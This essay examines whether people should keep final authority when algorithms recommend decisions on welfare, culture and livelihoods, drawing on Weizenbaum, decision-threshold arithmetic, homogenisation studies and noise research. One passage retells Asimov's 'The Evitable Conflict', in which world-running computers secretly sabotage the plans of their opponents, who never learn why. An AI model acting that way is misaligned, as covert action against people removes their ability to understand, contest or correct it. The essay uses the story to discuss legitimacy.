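# Should People Keep the Final Say Over Culture and Livelihoods When Algorithms Can Recommend Decisions?

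## The question and its terms

People now use algorithms to help make decisions they used to make without them. A council can get a recommendation on how many hours of home care a resident needs, an arts funder on which applications to support, and a ministry on whether to subsidize a failing local industry. An algorithmic recommendation is a proposed decision, on a single case or a policy, produced by a formula, a statistical model or an AI system. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether people should keep the final say when such recommendations are available.

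One side holds that people should keep the final say. On this view, an algorithm's recommendation may save time and may even be right, but it cannot replace an official's judgement of a particular person, public debate about what a community wants, or fact-finding and research that others can repeat. In his 2025 essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Andrew Sorota argues that the danger is that AI will gradually move from assisting with decisions to making them, as people hand over collective judgement to systems that cannot acknowledge anyone's dignity.

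Opponents of giving people the final say point to flaws in human judgment. Two officials can read the same file and reach different answers, and one official can reach different answers on different days. People also let a vivid detail outweigh evidence that predicts better. If a formula makes fewer mistakes than the person who supervises it, letting that person override it brings back some of those mistakes, which harm applicants, patients and workers.

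Both positions allow the use of algorithms. Sorota grants that AI can make certain decisions more efficient and less biased, and might save lives. A defender of formulas can accept that people choose the goals. The two sides disagree about which should prevail when an algorithm's output conflicts with a person's judgement. This is a question about final authority, the power to settle a decision so that no one else's judgement can replace it within the same process.

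### Three kinds of recommendation

The simplest kind of algorithm is a fixed scoring formula. For example, a funder might give each application up to 40 points for community benefit, 30 for its budget and 30 for the applicant's record, and fund every application that scores above 70. Anyone can add up the points by hand and see which item kept an applicant from getting a grant.

A statistical prediction comes from a model fitted to past cases. A benefits agency might use one to estimate the probability that a new claim contains an error. The prediction becomes a recommendation only when somebody sets a threshold for acting on it, such as "investigate every claim above 20 per cent".

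A general AI model, by contrast, gives advice in prose. An official describes a town's shipyard, asks whether to extend its subsidy, and gets several paragraphs of reasons and a conclusion. Nobody has written down weights or a threshold for the shipyard, and a slightly different question may get a different answer.

Arguments about one kind of algorithm often don't apply to the others. Evidence that formulas predict better than clinicians does not show that a chatbot gives good advice on industrial policy, and an objection to models nobody can read does not apply to the funder's points table.

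### The ladder of authority

Any of these tools can have more or less power over the outcome, depending on the procedure around it. We can think of this power as having four levels.

1. The algorithm informs. An official reads an estimate, say the hours of care that people with similar needs have used, and works out the decision alone.
2. The algorithm proposes. It recommends a definite outcome, and nothing happens until a person adopts it.
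3. The algorithm decides unless overridden. Its output takes effect by default, and a person may set it aside in a given case, which is what "override" means.
4. The algorithm decides with no override. Its output takes effect and nobody within the process can replace it.

On the first three rungs a person has final authority, at least on paper. The step from the second to the third matters because it changes what happens when nobody acts. When an overworked office ignores a proposal, the case stays undecided, but when it ignores a default, the algorithm's output becomes the decision.

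The ladder leaves out the influence an algorithm can have by selecting the information people see. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) list four functions that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They add that automation changes the work left to people as well as replacing part of it. An official on the lowest rung may therefore decide freely, but from a file whose contents an algorithm has already chosen.

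Offices can also give algorithms more authority without anyone choosing to. In Sorota's account, officials with backlogs and tight budgets rely on whatever looks objective, so a recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. Sorota cites the Netherlands, where the government used automated systems to track welfare benefits with minimal human intervention. This led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

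### Who signs and who settles the outcome

Formal authority belongs to whoever has the right to decide and signs the decision. Effective authority belongs to whoever's judgement actually settles the outcome. The distinction comes from the economics of organisations, where Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior and a subordinate choosing among projects. (Their term for effective authority is "real authority".)

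In the model, the superior has a probability E of learning what the projects are worth, which rises with her effort. The subordinate has a probability e of learning the same. If the superior has learned the facts, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she has learned nothing and he has learned something, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice could easily be worse. His judgement therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − E) × e. For example, if a grants officer has time to study one file in ten and her subordinate almost always has a proposal ready, she settles about a tenth of the decisions, even though she signs them all.

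Aghion and Tirole treat this rubber-stamping as rational when the two parties' interests overlap enough. Overload and urgency both make it more common, so a superior who is neither lazy nor cowardly can still lose effective control by having too much to sign.

Algorithms differ from the subordinate in this model, who recommends nothing and admits his ignorance when he is uninformed, because a really bad project would hurt him too. A scoring formula has nothing at stake and will return a number even when half the facts in a file are missing. Unless its designers have built in a warning about thin evidence, approving its output unread is riskier than approving the subordinate's proposal unread.

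The model also shows why counting overrides is a poor way to measure who is in charge. A superior who knows the facts may agree with every proposal she receives and still hold effective authority, because she would have rejected a bad one. Sorota, by contrast, describes a clerk who seldom overrides the machine, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because the clerk has forgotten how. Both would leave the same record, so telling them apart requires knowing what each would have done with a wrong recommendation.

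### Cases, rules and public debate

A case decision applies existing rules to one person, grant or place, such as whether a theatre gets its funding or a claimant gets a carer on Sundays. A rule decision sets the goals, weights and criteria that govern many cases, such as whether audience size should count for more than artistic novelty. Someone can consistently want algorithms to have final authority over case decisions and no authority over rule decisions.

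Making a policy and carrying it out are not fully separate, though. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues that carrying out a policy, especially at street level, creates and changes it as often as it executes it. Officials who quietly stop enforcing a harsh deadline, for example, have in effect amended it case by case. If an algorithm decides the cases, officials can no longer do this. Whether that is a loss depends on whether they were correcting the rule or undermining it, which we can't tell just from their being human.

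Human judgement also comes in two forms, which people in the dispute tend to conflate. One is the judgement of an official, who may act alone and in private. The other is democratic deliberation, a public exchange of reasons among people treated as equals that leads to a collective decision. Ireland's citizens' assemblies are an example. As Sorota describes them, randomly selected citizens hear experts and stakeholders, deliberate, and make recommendations to the government. One such process led to the referendum that repealed the country's constitutional restriction on abortion.

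Either form can occur without the other. When a minister cancels a regional subsidy without public debate, a human has the last word. A town could spend a year debating who should get priority for housing, vote on a points system, and let software apply it with no person involved in any single allocation. Someone who wants "humans in control" has to say which of these is worse. Read closely, Sorota's complaint also applies to representative government, which already invites citizens to voice preferences every few years and leaves daily decisions to officials, regulators and experts. Keeping officials in charge would do little to answer it.

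Three more terms come up throughout the argument. Legitimacy is a decision procedure's moral standing to impose its results on people who disagree with them. Philosophers differ over what confers it. Deference means adopting another's conclusion without judging the reasons for oneself. It is often sensible, and Sorota accepts deferring to neurosurgeons about neurosurgery. She objects only when the habit spreads to moral questions or questions about who gets what. Opacity means that the people affected cannot learn or understand why an algorithm gave the output it did.

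Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", which Sorota retells, separates these notions. Four vast computers run the world economy in peace and prosperity. They also sabotage the plans of a few people who are working against them, and those people will never find out why their plans failed or how to seek redress. A reader who is uneasy despite the good results thinks that legitimacy requires something more. Publishing the computers' reasons might not be enough either, since a decision can be explained to people and still be imposed on them.

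### Where the dispute began

One half of the dispute is about accuracy, and the psychologist Paul Meehl gave it its modern form in 1954. He asked whether clinicians or statistical formulas make better predictions from the same kind of facts, and concluded that the studies favoured the formulas. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his contribution, credits him with putting that question at the centre of applied psychology.

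Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the other half of the question. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed sentences into questions. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Her request alarmed him, as did the enthusiasm of psychiatrists who saw a future in automated therapy.

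In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. In the central passage, which Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct. But he wrote that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He drew on Hannah Arendt's criticism of policy makers who calculated where they should have judged, an influence Berry traces in *The Limits of Computation* (2023).

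The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan reduced the book to an informal argument. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, sets it out:

- It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience resists description in any language.
- Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

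Critics attacked both premises. Buchanan doubted that the first could settle particular cases, since we sometimes want institutions to treat us as anonymous units, as in voting. On the second premise, Weizenbaum (1976) argued in *A Response to John McCarthy* that a computer gets its knowledge of the world through experience unlike a human being's, so its intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs. This is easy to mistake for a claim that machines are stupid, but Weizenbaum denied holding that view and said he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer could attain.

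John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was unpersuaded. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he offered a counterexample: people who are both deaf and blind have very different experience from others but still come to see the world in surprisingly similar ways. This seems to me only a partial answer.

The example shows that a mind can do without some senses, but deaf-blind people still grow up with human bodies and families, so it doesn't settle whether a mind could do without a human life altogether.

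Their disagreement over therapy was more fundamental. McCarthy had written that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient. McCarthy answered that lobotomy is not a cure if it destroys essential parts of a personality. On his view, every real harm should be counted in the outcome, and after that there is nothing left to object to. Weizenbaum thought one objection would remain, which was the harm done to people by leading them to see themselves as objects. Much of the present dispute is still about whether that harm is one more outcome to count or a different kind of reason.

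Weizenbaum wavers on how long the prohibition lasts. "Always and necessarily" sounds permanent, but he ends the same passage by saying that, since we do not *now* have ways of making computers wise, we ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. On that second version, the ban would lapse if machines became wise, and the argument would become one about evidence.

Weizenbaum also made an argument about responsibility that does not depend on machines being alien. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes large government and military programs that teams had patched together over years. By the time such a program comes into use, most of its programmers have left and no one understands how it works. Decisions then follow criteria that nobody knows explicitly, and nobody dares to change those criteria for fear of breaking the system. Policy makers still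 believe that they decide, but no human being answers for the result, and critics have no theory to dispute.

This second argument is narrower, because Weizenbaum exempted programs that rest on explicit theories, such as Mathlab, a mathematics system of the time. Programming errors aside, a user who rejects one of Mathlab's results must be disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics. The funder's points table would be exempt for the same reason. Buchanan also drew from the book the standard that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. A manager who met this standard would resolve the worry about responsibility. The first argument would still apply, because on Weizenbaum's view a judge who fully understood a sentencing program and endorsed its output would have given it a task it ought not to have.

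## Value choices in decisions about wellbeing and culture

Weizenbaum's objection to the sentencing program would stand even if the program never made a mistake. Another argument against letting recommendations settle decisions is easier to test, because part of it is arithmetic. It concerns the step from a prediction to a recommendation:

- To recommend an action on the strength of a prediction, someone has to judge how bad each possible mistake would be.
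- Evidence about the world does not settle how bad those mistakes would be.
- In decisions about wellbeing and culture, the people who have to live with the result should make that judgement.
- Therefore an algorithm's recommendation cannot settle such a decision by itself.

A defender of formulas could accept the claim about mistakes and still reject the conclusion, so a particular case helps show how much the claim supports that conclusion.

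### The decision threshold

Suppose a ministry is considering a protective measure, and a model gives a probability p that harm will follow if the ministry does nothing. The ministry can err by acting when no harm was coming, which causes a loss N (for "needless"), or by failing to act when harm was coming, which causes a loss F (for "failure"). Each loss measures how much worse things turn out than they would have after the right choice.

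If the ministry acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and its expected cost is (1 − p) × N. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × F. Acting is better when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × N. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (N + F) > N, and therefore:

p > N / (N + F)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on how bad the two mistakes are, so a better estimate of p doesn't help determine it.

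In an invented case, a town's fishing fleet depends on a fuel subsidy, and a model gives a 30 per cent chance that ending the subsidy would destroy the fleet. The town's residents think losing the fleet would be four times as bad as paying a subsidy the boats didn't need, so they would keep the subsidy if the risk were above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. A treasury official thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so her threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent, and she would end the subsidy. She and the residents accept the same forecast, and neither has made an error of reasoning.

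Residents can agree on what to do without agreeing on exactly how bad losing the fleet is compared with paying a needless subsidy. At a 30 per cent risk, the subsidy should stay if losing the fleet is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless payment. One resident who puts the ratio at three and another who puts it at fifty can therefore both vote to keep it. Almost everybody can agree when the forecast is extreme. At a 95 per cent risk, a person would want to end the subsidy only if they thought a needless payment was more than 19 times as bad as losing the fleet. The premise about mistakes is therefore true of every recommendation, but the value judgement sometimes makes no practical difference.

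Facts other than the forecast can matter as much as values do. The threshold above assumes that the subsidy is certain to save the fleet, but suppose it would save a doomed fleet only half the time. On the residents' weights, paying the subsidy counts as a loss of 1 and losing the fleet as a loss of 5, before deducting the money the ministry saved by not paying. Paying is then worthwhile only if p × ½ × 5 is greater than 1, which puts the threshold at 40 per cent. The residents should now forgo the subsidy, even though they value the fleet as much as before.

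Comparing expected costs is itself a value choice. Someone might think a ministry shouldn't gamble with a town's only large employer, even when the average outcome favours the gamble. The two costs also fall on different people. A needless subsidy takes a few pence from each of millions of taxpayers, while the loss of the fleet deprives a few hundred households of their livelihoods. Anyone who sets a single ratio between these costs has already decided whether the loss is worse because it falls on so few people.

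### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason to doubt that we can keep values out of the model by letting it report the 30 per cent and letting people choose the threshold. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

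Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, as the fishing model seems to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a statement such as "the probability is 30 per cent" is also a hypothesis, which somebody has to accept on incomplete evidence.

Heather Douglas illustrated this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with studies of the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed cancer. A researcher who counts the doubtful slides as cancerous will more often overstate the danger, and one who leaves them out will more often understate it. Researchers make this choice before they calculate a probability, so a regulator can't undo it by picking a different threshold.

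The designers of the fishing model face similar choices. They must decide whether a fleet that has lost half its boats counts as destroyed, and whether ports in other countries are similar enough to learn from. Suppose counting a half-lost fleet as destroyed raises the forecast from 30 to 55 per cent. The treasury official, whose threshold is 50 per cent, would then keep the subsidy because of a definition she may never have seen.

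This is a stronger reason to publish such choices than to give officials the final say. The designers could report both figures, 30 and 55, and show why they differ. An experienced official who feels that the fleet is in danger has also settled on a meaning for "in danger", but has left less of a record of it. A chatbot is in some ways more like that official than like the fishing model.

### What counts as wellbeing

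The ministry also has to decide what it means by "bad". It could measure wellbeing by income, which counts what people can buy, or by life satisfaction, which relies on surveys that ask people to rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10. Health economists often count health-adjusted years, which weight each year of life from 0 (no better than being dead) to 1 (full health), so ten years at 0.8 count as eight.

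These measures can support different decisions. Imagine that closing the fleet and retraining its crews would raise their average income from £26,000 to £30,000, lower their life satisfaction from 7.8 to 7.1, and add 0.6 health-adjusted years per person because fishing is dangerous. The ministry should close the fleet if it goes by income and health, but keep it if it goes by life satisfaction. Even if other researchers repeated and confirmed all three measurements, the ministry would still have to choose how much weight to give each one.

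Each measure involves further value choices. An extra £1,000 counts the same for a boat's owner as for a deckhand unless someone gives the deckhand's gain more weight. People get used to losses, so the town's life satisfaction might recover within a few years. An analyst who treats this as a real recovery will estimate a much smaller loss than one who treats it as resignation. Health weights usually come from asking people how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. People who have the condition often rate life with it higher than people who only imagine it, so an agency must decide whom to ask.

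Governments have mostly left the definition of wellbeing open. In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the news site Observer describes as the only global instrument on AI that explicitly covers culture. Under the Recommendation, AI should improve people's quality of life, but individuals and groups are free to define what that means as long as nobody's rights are violated. This principle is reasonable for a document that has to apply to nearly every country, but it is less useful to an agency with one budget, because the people it serves will define quality of life differently and it can fund only some of what they want.

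Another clause in the Recommendation calls for "final human determination" where a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death. The end of a fishing fleet or the death of a language could qualify. The clause rules out algorithms with no override in such cases, but it does not settle the choice of weights.

### Losses with no common measure

So far the difficulty has been that people hold different ratios, but with culture there may be no ratio at all. An arts funder might have only enough money to record the last speakers of a dialect or to keep a puppet theatre open. After thinking hard, a panel member can't say that either is better. If the two were equal in value, any small improvement to one should make it better, just as adding a penny to one of two equal piles of coins makes it worth more. But when the theatre offers one more performance a year, she still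 can't say which is better. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this as the mark of incommensurability, where neither option is better and the two are not equal.

The threshold formula can't be used in such a case because it needs a value for F relative to N. An economist may correctly object that the panel member's eventual choice will imply a ratio. Anyone who ends the fishing subsidy at a 30 per cent risk, for example, has acted as if losing the fleet were less than 2.3 times as bad as a needless payment. But she can't use that ratio to make the choice, because it comes from the choice itself. People can always give an algorithm a number, but this doesn't show that the number existed before they chose.

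Incommensurability is also a reason not to overstate the case for human judgement. If there is no correct ratio for weighing the values, the panel can't find one either. It can commit to an option and answer for that choice, which is worth something but is different from getting the answer right.

### Arendt on plurality, natality and judgement

Sometimes the people deciding don't yet know what they value. In *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog (2021) bases an argument about algorithms on this possibility, using three ideas from Hannah Arendt. Plurality means that people meet as equals, each a distinct person rather than a collection of attributes. Natality is the human capacity to begin something new, which Arendt linked to the fact that every birth brings a newcomer into the world. Judgement means assessing a particular thing without a ready-made rule, by imagining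 how it looks from other people's positions.

Herzog thinks algorithmic decisions lack all three. A recommender system handles a reader as a set of data points, and more data only sorts her into finer categories. The system projects past correlations into the future. It also needs somebody to specify in advance what matters, though in many situations people find that out along the way. In her example, a good social worker reflects with a client on what the help is supposed to achieve, and the client's history may not fit any box on the questionnaire.

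Residents of the fishing town might similarly start debating the subsidy by talking about jobs, then discover after several evenings that they mostly fear their children will have no reason to stay. A survey taken before the first meeting would have accurately recorded the weight they gave to jobs but missed this deeper concern. The threshold formula requires people to have settled their weights first, so applying it before these discussions would be too early.

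Her claims about what algorithms can't do hold up less well today. She writes that they "might be able to find new means but cannot find new ends", partly because AI in 2021 worked only within narrow domains. One example is a recipe program that combines flavours but can't realise that tonight's guests would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems. A present-day chatbot could suggest exactly that if its user mentioned the guests' mood. She also thought that people could only try to game an algorithm, since trying to persuade it made no sense. People now often argue with chatbots and get them to change their answers, though it isn't always clear whether this is persuasion or another way of gaming them.

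Learning from the past doesn't rule out new ideas either, since people have nothing else to learn from. Herzog's narrower point still holds: natality involves other people and a will to do something new, as well as originality. A model could propose something nobody in the town had thought of, such as turning the harbour into a school for wooden boatbuilding, but this becomes one of the town's aims only if people there take it up. Her historical example fits this reading. The treatment of drug addicts changed when people stopped seeing addiction as a purely medical problem and began to consider its social setting, and that took political struggle as well as a good idea.

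A more ordinary worry is that models that learn from existing material can produce images more skewed than the society they came from. Observer cites figures from the UNESCO expert group discussed below: women appear in 23 per cent of images by the generator Midjourney but make up 46.8 per cent of the US labour market, and people of African descent appear in 9 per cent but make up 12.6 per cent. Designers can correct such a skew, as Herzog accepts, but they then have to decide whether the images should match today's workforce or a fairer one, and data about today's workforce cannot settle that choice.

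She doesn't reject algorithms, and presents all this as one set of reasons to weigh against others, such as the risk that an official with wide discretion may use it for private gain. She often prefers a diverse group talking face to face to any single decision-maker, but that requires such a group to exist. She doubts that software will replace discussion among senior executives, but expects it to do so at lower levels, for instance when an allocation system replaces the daily meeting where a team of caseworkers divides up its cases.

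### Homogenisation

A narrow-minded panel harms the artists who apply to it. If many funders, publishers and writers rely on similar models, the same narrowness could affect a whole culture, because their judgments would be correlated. If ten regional funders each have a 70 per cent chance of rejecting an unusual project and judge independently, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. If all ten follow the same model, that chance rises to 70 per cent, even though no single funder treats the artist less fairly than before.

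Switching to another supplier may bring less variety than a funder would hope, because different language models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning, with 1 as the maximum similarity score. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company, asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, produced the same one word for word.

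In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think the evidence for this effect is much weaker than it looks. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score as similar even when their ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some effect remained. But nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell whether people's answers would have varied more.

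They reran the study's best-known example by asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. That share is high, but "time is a river" is a cliché among people too, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They also found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured variety. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) identifies another weakness of the similarity score, which is its sensitivity to text length.

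Experiments that compare people working with and without a model provide the missing human baseline. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, summarises several. Doshi and Hauser found that access to a model's ideas made individual stories better and more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that essays became less diverse across authors when people wrote with an instruction-tuned model, one given extra training to follow requests. Sourati and colleagues also analysed 880,000 texts and found that the core content stayed the same while the writing became simpler and more uniform.

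That last result is probably reassuring for a ministry summarising a budget, but less so for dialect poetry, where much of what people want to preserve is in the style. The effect could also reinforce itself. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), models tend to produce common patterns, users absorb these into their own speech and writing, and the patterns become more common still. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments on stories and essays cover only its first step.

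None of these studies measured funding decisions. The nearest evidence comes from another part of the work by Jiang and colleagues, who collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people judging each example. Models acting as judges matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in overall quality but people's tastes differed. Arts funders receive many applications that are similar in quality and divide opinion in this way.

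Cultural bodies already treat homogenisation as a threat. A UNESCO expert group on AI and culture called on governments in a September 2025 report to counter algorithmic homogenisation and keep human creative agency central, according to the Network of European Museum Organisations' summary, *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*. *The Risks of “Cultural Invisibility” in the Age of AI*, by the legal scholar Andrea Crismani (2025), highlights the group's concern about model collapse, in which models that learn mostly from other models' output lose variety. The experts fear that cultures and languages with little material online would suffer most. The risk depends partly on how much human work developers keep in the training data.

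Algorithms can also promote cultural diversity. Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, strongly criticises AI's effect on diversity in her report *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025), which relies heavily on written submissions from artists, governments and researchers. Yet she praises the streaming service TV5MondePlus for using AI to promote works that audiences might otherwise overlook. A recommender designed to maximise sales will produce different results from one designed to promote neglected films, and somebody has to choose between those aims.

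### A community's claim over its heritage and language

Training models on more material from underrepresented cultures could reduce homogenisation, but Xanthaki warns that it can cause other harm. If developers collect a people's songs and designs without consent, sacred or private material becomes training data and the community loses control over how others present it. Her example is fashion prints "inspired" by Māori or Nigerian motifs, made without consulting or acknowledging the people they came from.

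A Māori community's claim to control its recordings doesn't depend on the model being inaccurate. Even if an AI system spoke perfect Māori and could predict without error which recordings the community would agree to release, the community could still object if an outside company released them based on that prediction. I may be certain that my neighbour would lend me her car, but I still have to ask. The same objection would apply to a human curator in a distant capital, so it supports the community's authority but does little to settle whether people in general should overrule machines.

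Keeping the final say is also compatible with heavy use of AI. Observer reports that Te Hiku Media, in New Zealand, has built its own Māori language tools to support Indigenous knowledge and data governance. In Quebec, according to Xanthaki, researchers at the Mila institute work with local communities to document and revive Indigenous languages using AI, but only to the extent that those communities agree to the use of their data.

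Formal protection is weaker. The 2021 Recommendation asks states to respect Indigenous peoples' self-governance of their data where relevant, but Xanthaki objects that its provisions against biased and discriminatory systems lack concrete measures and monitoring. In September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and the research centre The GovLab held a meeting in New York about "data commons", through which communities would set the terms of access to their linguistic and cultural material. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) notes that the meeting led to a mentoring programme for five or six projects but no binding rules.

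The same article describes Yangting Wen and Marzudi Md Yunus's review of 382 papers on AI and historic buildings. Of these papers, 44 per cent came from China, 17 per cent from Italy and 8 per cent from Spain, while very few came from Africa or South America. The reviewers looked only at English-language papers in one database, so the real imbalance may be smaller. Still, a model trained to assess damage and authenticity mainly on Chinese and Italian monuments could misjudge a mud-brick mosque whose community replasters it every year. It might record the replastering as a loss of original material, when the people who use the building see it as proper care.

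Who speaks for a community is often unclear. Elders may want to restrict recordings that younger speakers in the cities need in order to learn the language. Because the community has a claim to self-government, outsiders shouldn't use predictions to resolve such a disagreement, but the community still has to resolve it.

### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that designers can find out what people value and build it into the model. This works for many wellbeing decisions. An agency that allocates home care thousands of times a year can ask residents how they would trade an hour of help with washing against an hour of company, write the answers into a formula and apply it consistently. If people set the weights, preferably in public, the formula could then settle each case without leaving out any value choice. The argument's conclusion fails for these case decisions, though it still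 holds for the rule decision that set the weights.

The reply works less well when people disagree sharply. Suppose 55 per cent of the fishing town's residents think losing the fleet is just as bad as a needless subsidy, and 45 per cent think it is ten times as bad. The median ratio is 1, which gives a threshold of 50 per cent, and the subsidy ends. The mean ratio from the same survey is 5.05, which gives a threshold of about 17 per cent, and the subsidy stays. The median favours the larger group and the mean favours the group that cares more, so the designers make a political choice when they pick one. Surveys also reveal little about values that people haven't formed yet, although a designer could repeat the survey after a debate.

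A different reply is that capable models can reason about values too. This refutes the view that machines can handle only means. A general model can show that the treasury official gave a similar loss much more weight last year, or identify an interest that everybody in the room has forgotten. Its advice on what matters may well be better than the average councillor's.

Good reasoning about values often ends in several defensible positions. A model that recommends one of them probably got that leaning from its training data and its developers' decisions about how it should answer. If some value questions have correct answers, and a model finds them more reliably than people do, the premise that evidence can't settle how bad a mistake is would look much weaker. Defenders of human authority would then have to argue that the people affected should make the judgement anyway. That claim needs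 its own defence, because it is unclear whether being right about what a town should care about entitles anyone to decide for it.

The third reply, which is correct, is that human arts panels have narrow tastes too. A fair comparison sets a real algorithm against real panels, whose members may have trained at the same few schools and know many of the applicants. A government can also change what counts as worthwhile culture within weeks, as the United States did when it cancelled humanities grants in 2025. So a model's conventional taste is not by itself a reason to prefer a panel.

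The comparison looks different across many funders. An unusual project has more chances of support from forty panels with different prejudices than from one widely used model, even if the model has better taste than most of the panels. How much this favours panels depends on how alike the models are, which the dispute over the hivemind study leaves open, and on how alike the panels are, which none of those studies measured. Designers could also build variety into a model. A fund might instruct its model to set aside a fifth of the budget for work unlike anything the fund has supported before, and might well become more adventurous than it was under its old panel, though someone would still have to decide how large that share should be.

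## The case for following algorithms: consistency and use of evidence

An artist with an unusual project benefits when forty panels disagree, because she can apply to more than one of them. A resident who needs home care usually sees a single assessor, so if assessors disagree, her hours depend on which one happens to visit. The main argument for following algorithms starts from cases like hers:

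- An office should treat like cases alike.
- Officials who judge cases on their own often treat like cases differently.
- An algorithm gives the same output whenever it gets the same facts, and it usually predicts more accurately from those facts than an official does.
- Therefore an office that follows an algorithm will be fairer and more accurate than one that relies on its officials' judgement.

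If fairness means treating like cases alike, consistency is enough to show that decisions are fair. Showing that they are accurate also requires a right answer to compare them with. An office that rejected every application would be perfectly consistent, so consistency isn't worth much unless the decisions are also reasonably good.

### How much people disagree

In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence of what they call noise, or unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. An excerpt in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) describes a study of US asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent. The random assignment makes it unlikely that one judge got much stronger cases. The same person's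 judgements can also vary. When software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71 per cent on average.

Two of the book's authors also ran a "noise audit" at an insurance company, in which several professionals judged the same files. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55 per cent between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43 per cent between adjusters settling identical claims. A 55 per cent difference could mean quotes of £725 and £1,275 for the same policy. When the authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10 per cent. Managers can underestimate this variation because an office rarely gives the same file to two people.

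*Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) summarises the three types of noise that the book describes. Level noise is the variation in how strict judges are in general. Pattern noise is the variation in how judges react to particular cases, so one who is harsh on thieves may be lenient with drunk drivers. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions with mood, tiredness or the weather.

A fixed formula removes all three, but a general AI model may not. An office that wants consistency from a chatbot would have to test for it, for instance by submitting the same file with the question worded in several ways.

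### Noise, bias and a care budget

Removing noise improves decisions only if it doesn't introduce a larger error of another kind. To compare the two, statisticians split the error in a single judgement into the bias, b, which is the average error across all the judgements, and a remainder, n, which averages zero. The squared error is then b² + 2bn + n². When we average this over many judgements, the middle term disappears, because n averages zero. The average of n² is the square of the noise, measured as a standard deviation. So:

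mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose each of 1,000 residents needs 10 hours of care a week. The council's assessors award 10 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds of their awards fall between 6 and 14 hours. Their bias is 0 and their noise is 4, so their mean squared error is 16. An algorithm that awards everyone 7 hours has a bias of −3 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 9.

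On this measure, the algorithm comes closer to what each person needs. It also prevents the worst outcomes. If their errors follow a bell curve, the assessors will give about 67 residents less than 4 hours, and the algorithm will give nobody that little.

For the group as a whole, the algorithm is much worse. It awards 7,000 hours a week where people need 10,000. The assessors' errors mostly cancel out, and their total will typically be within about 130 hours of the right one. The algorithm's 3,000-hour shortfall amounts to about 85 full-time carers' jobs at 35 hours a week, and relatives would have to make up much of it unpaid.

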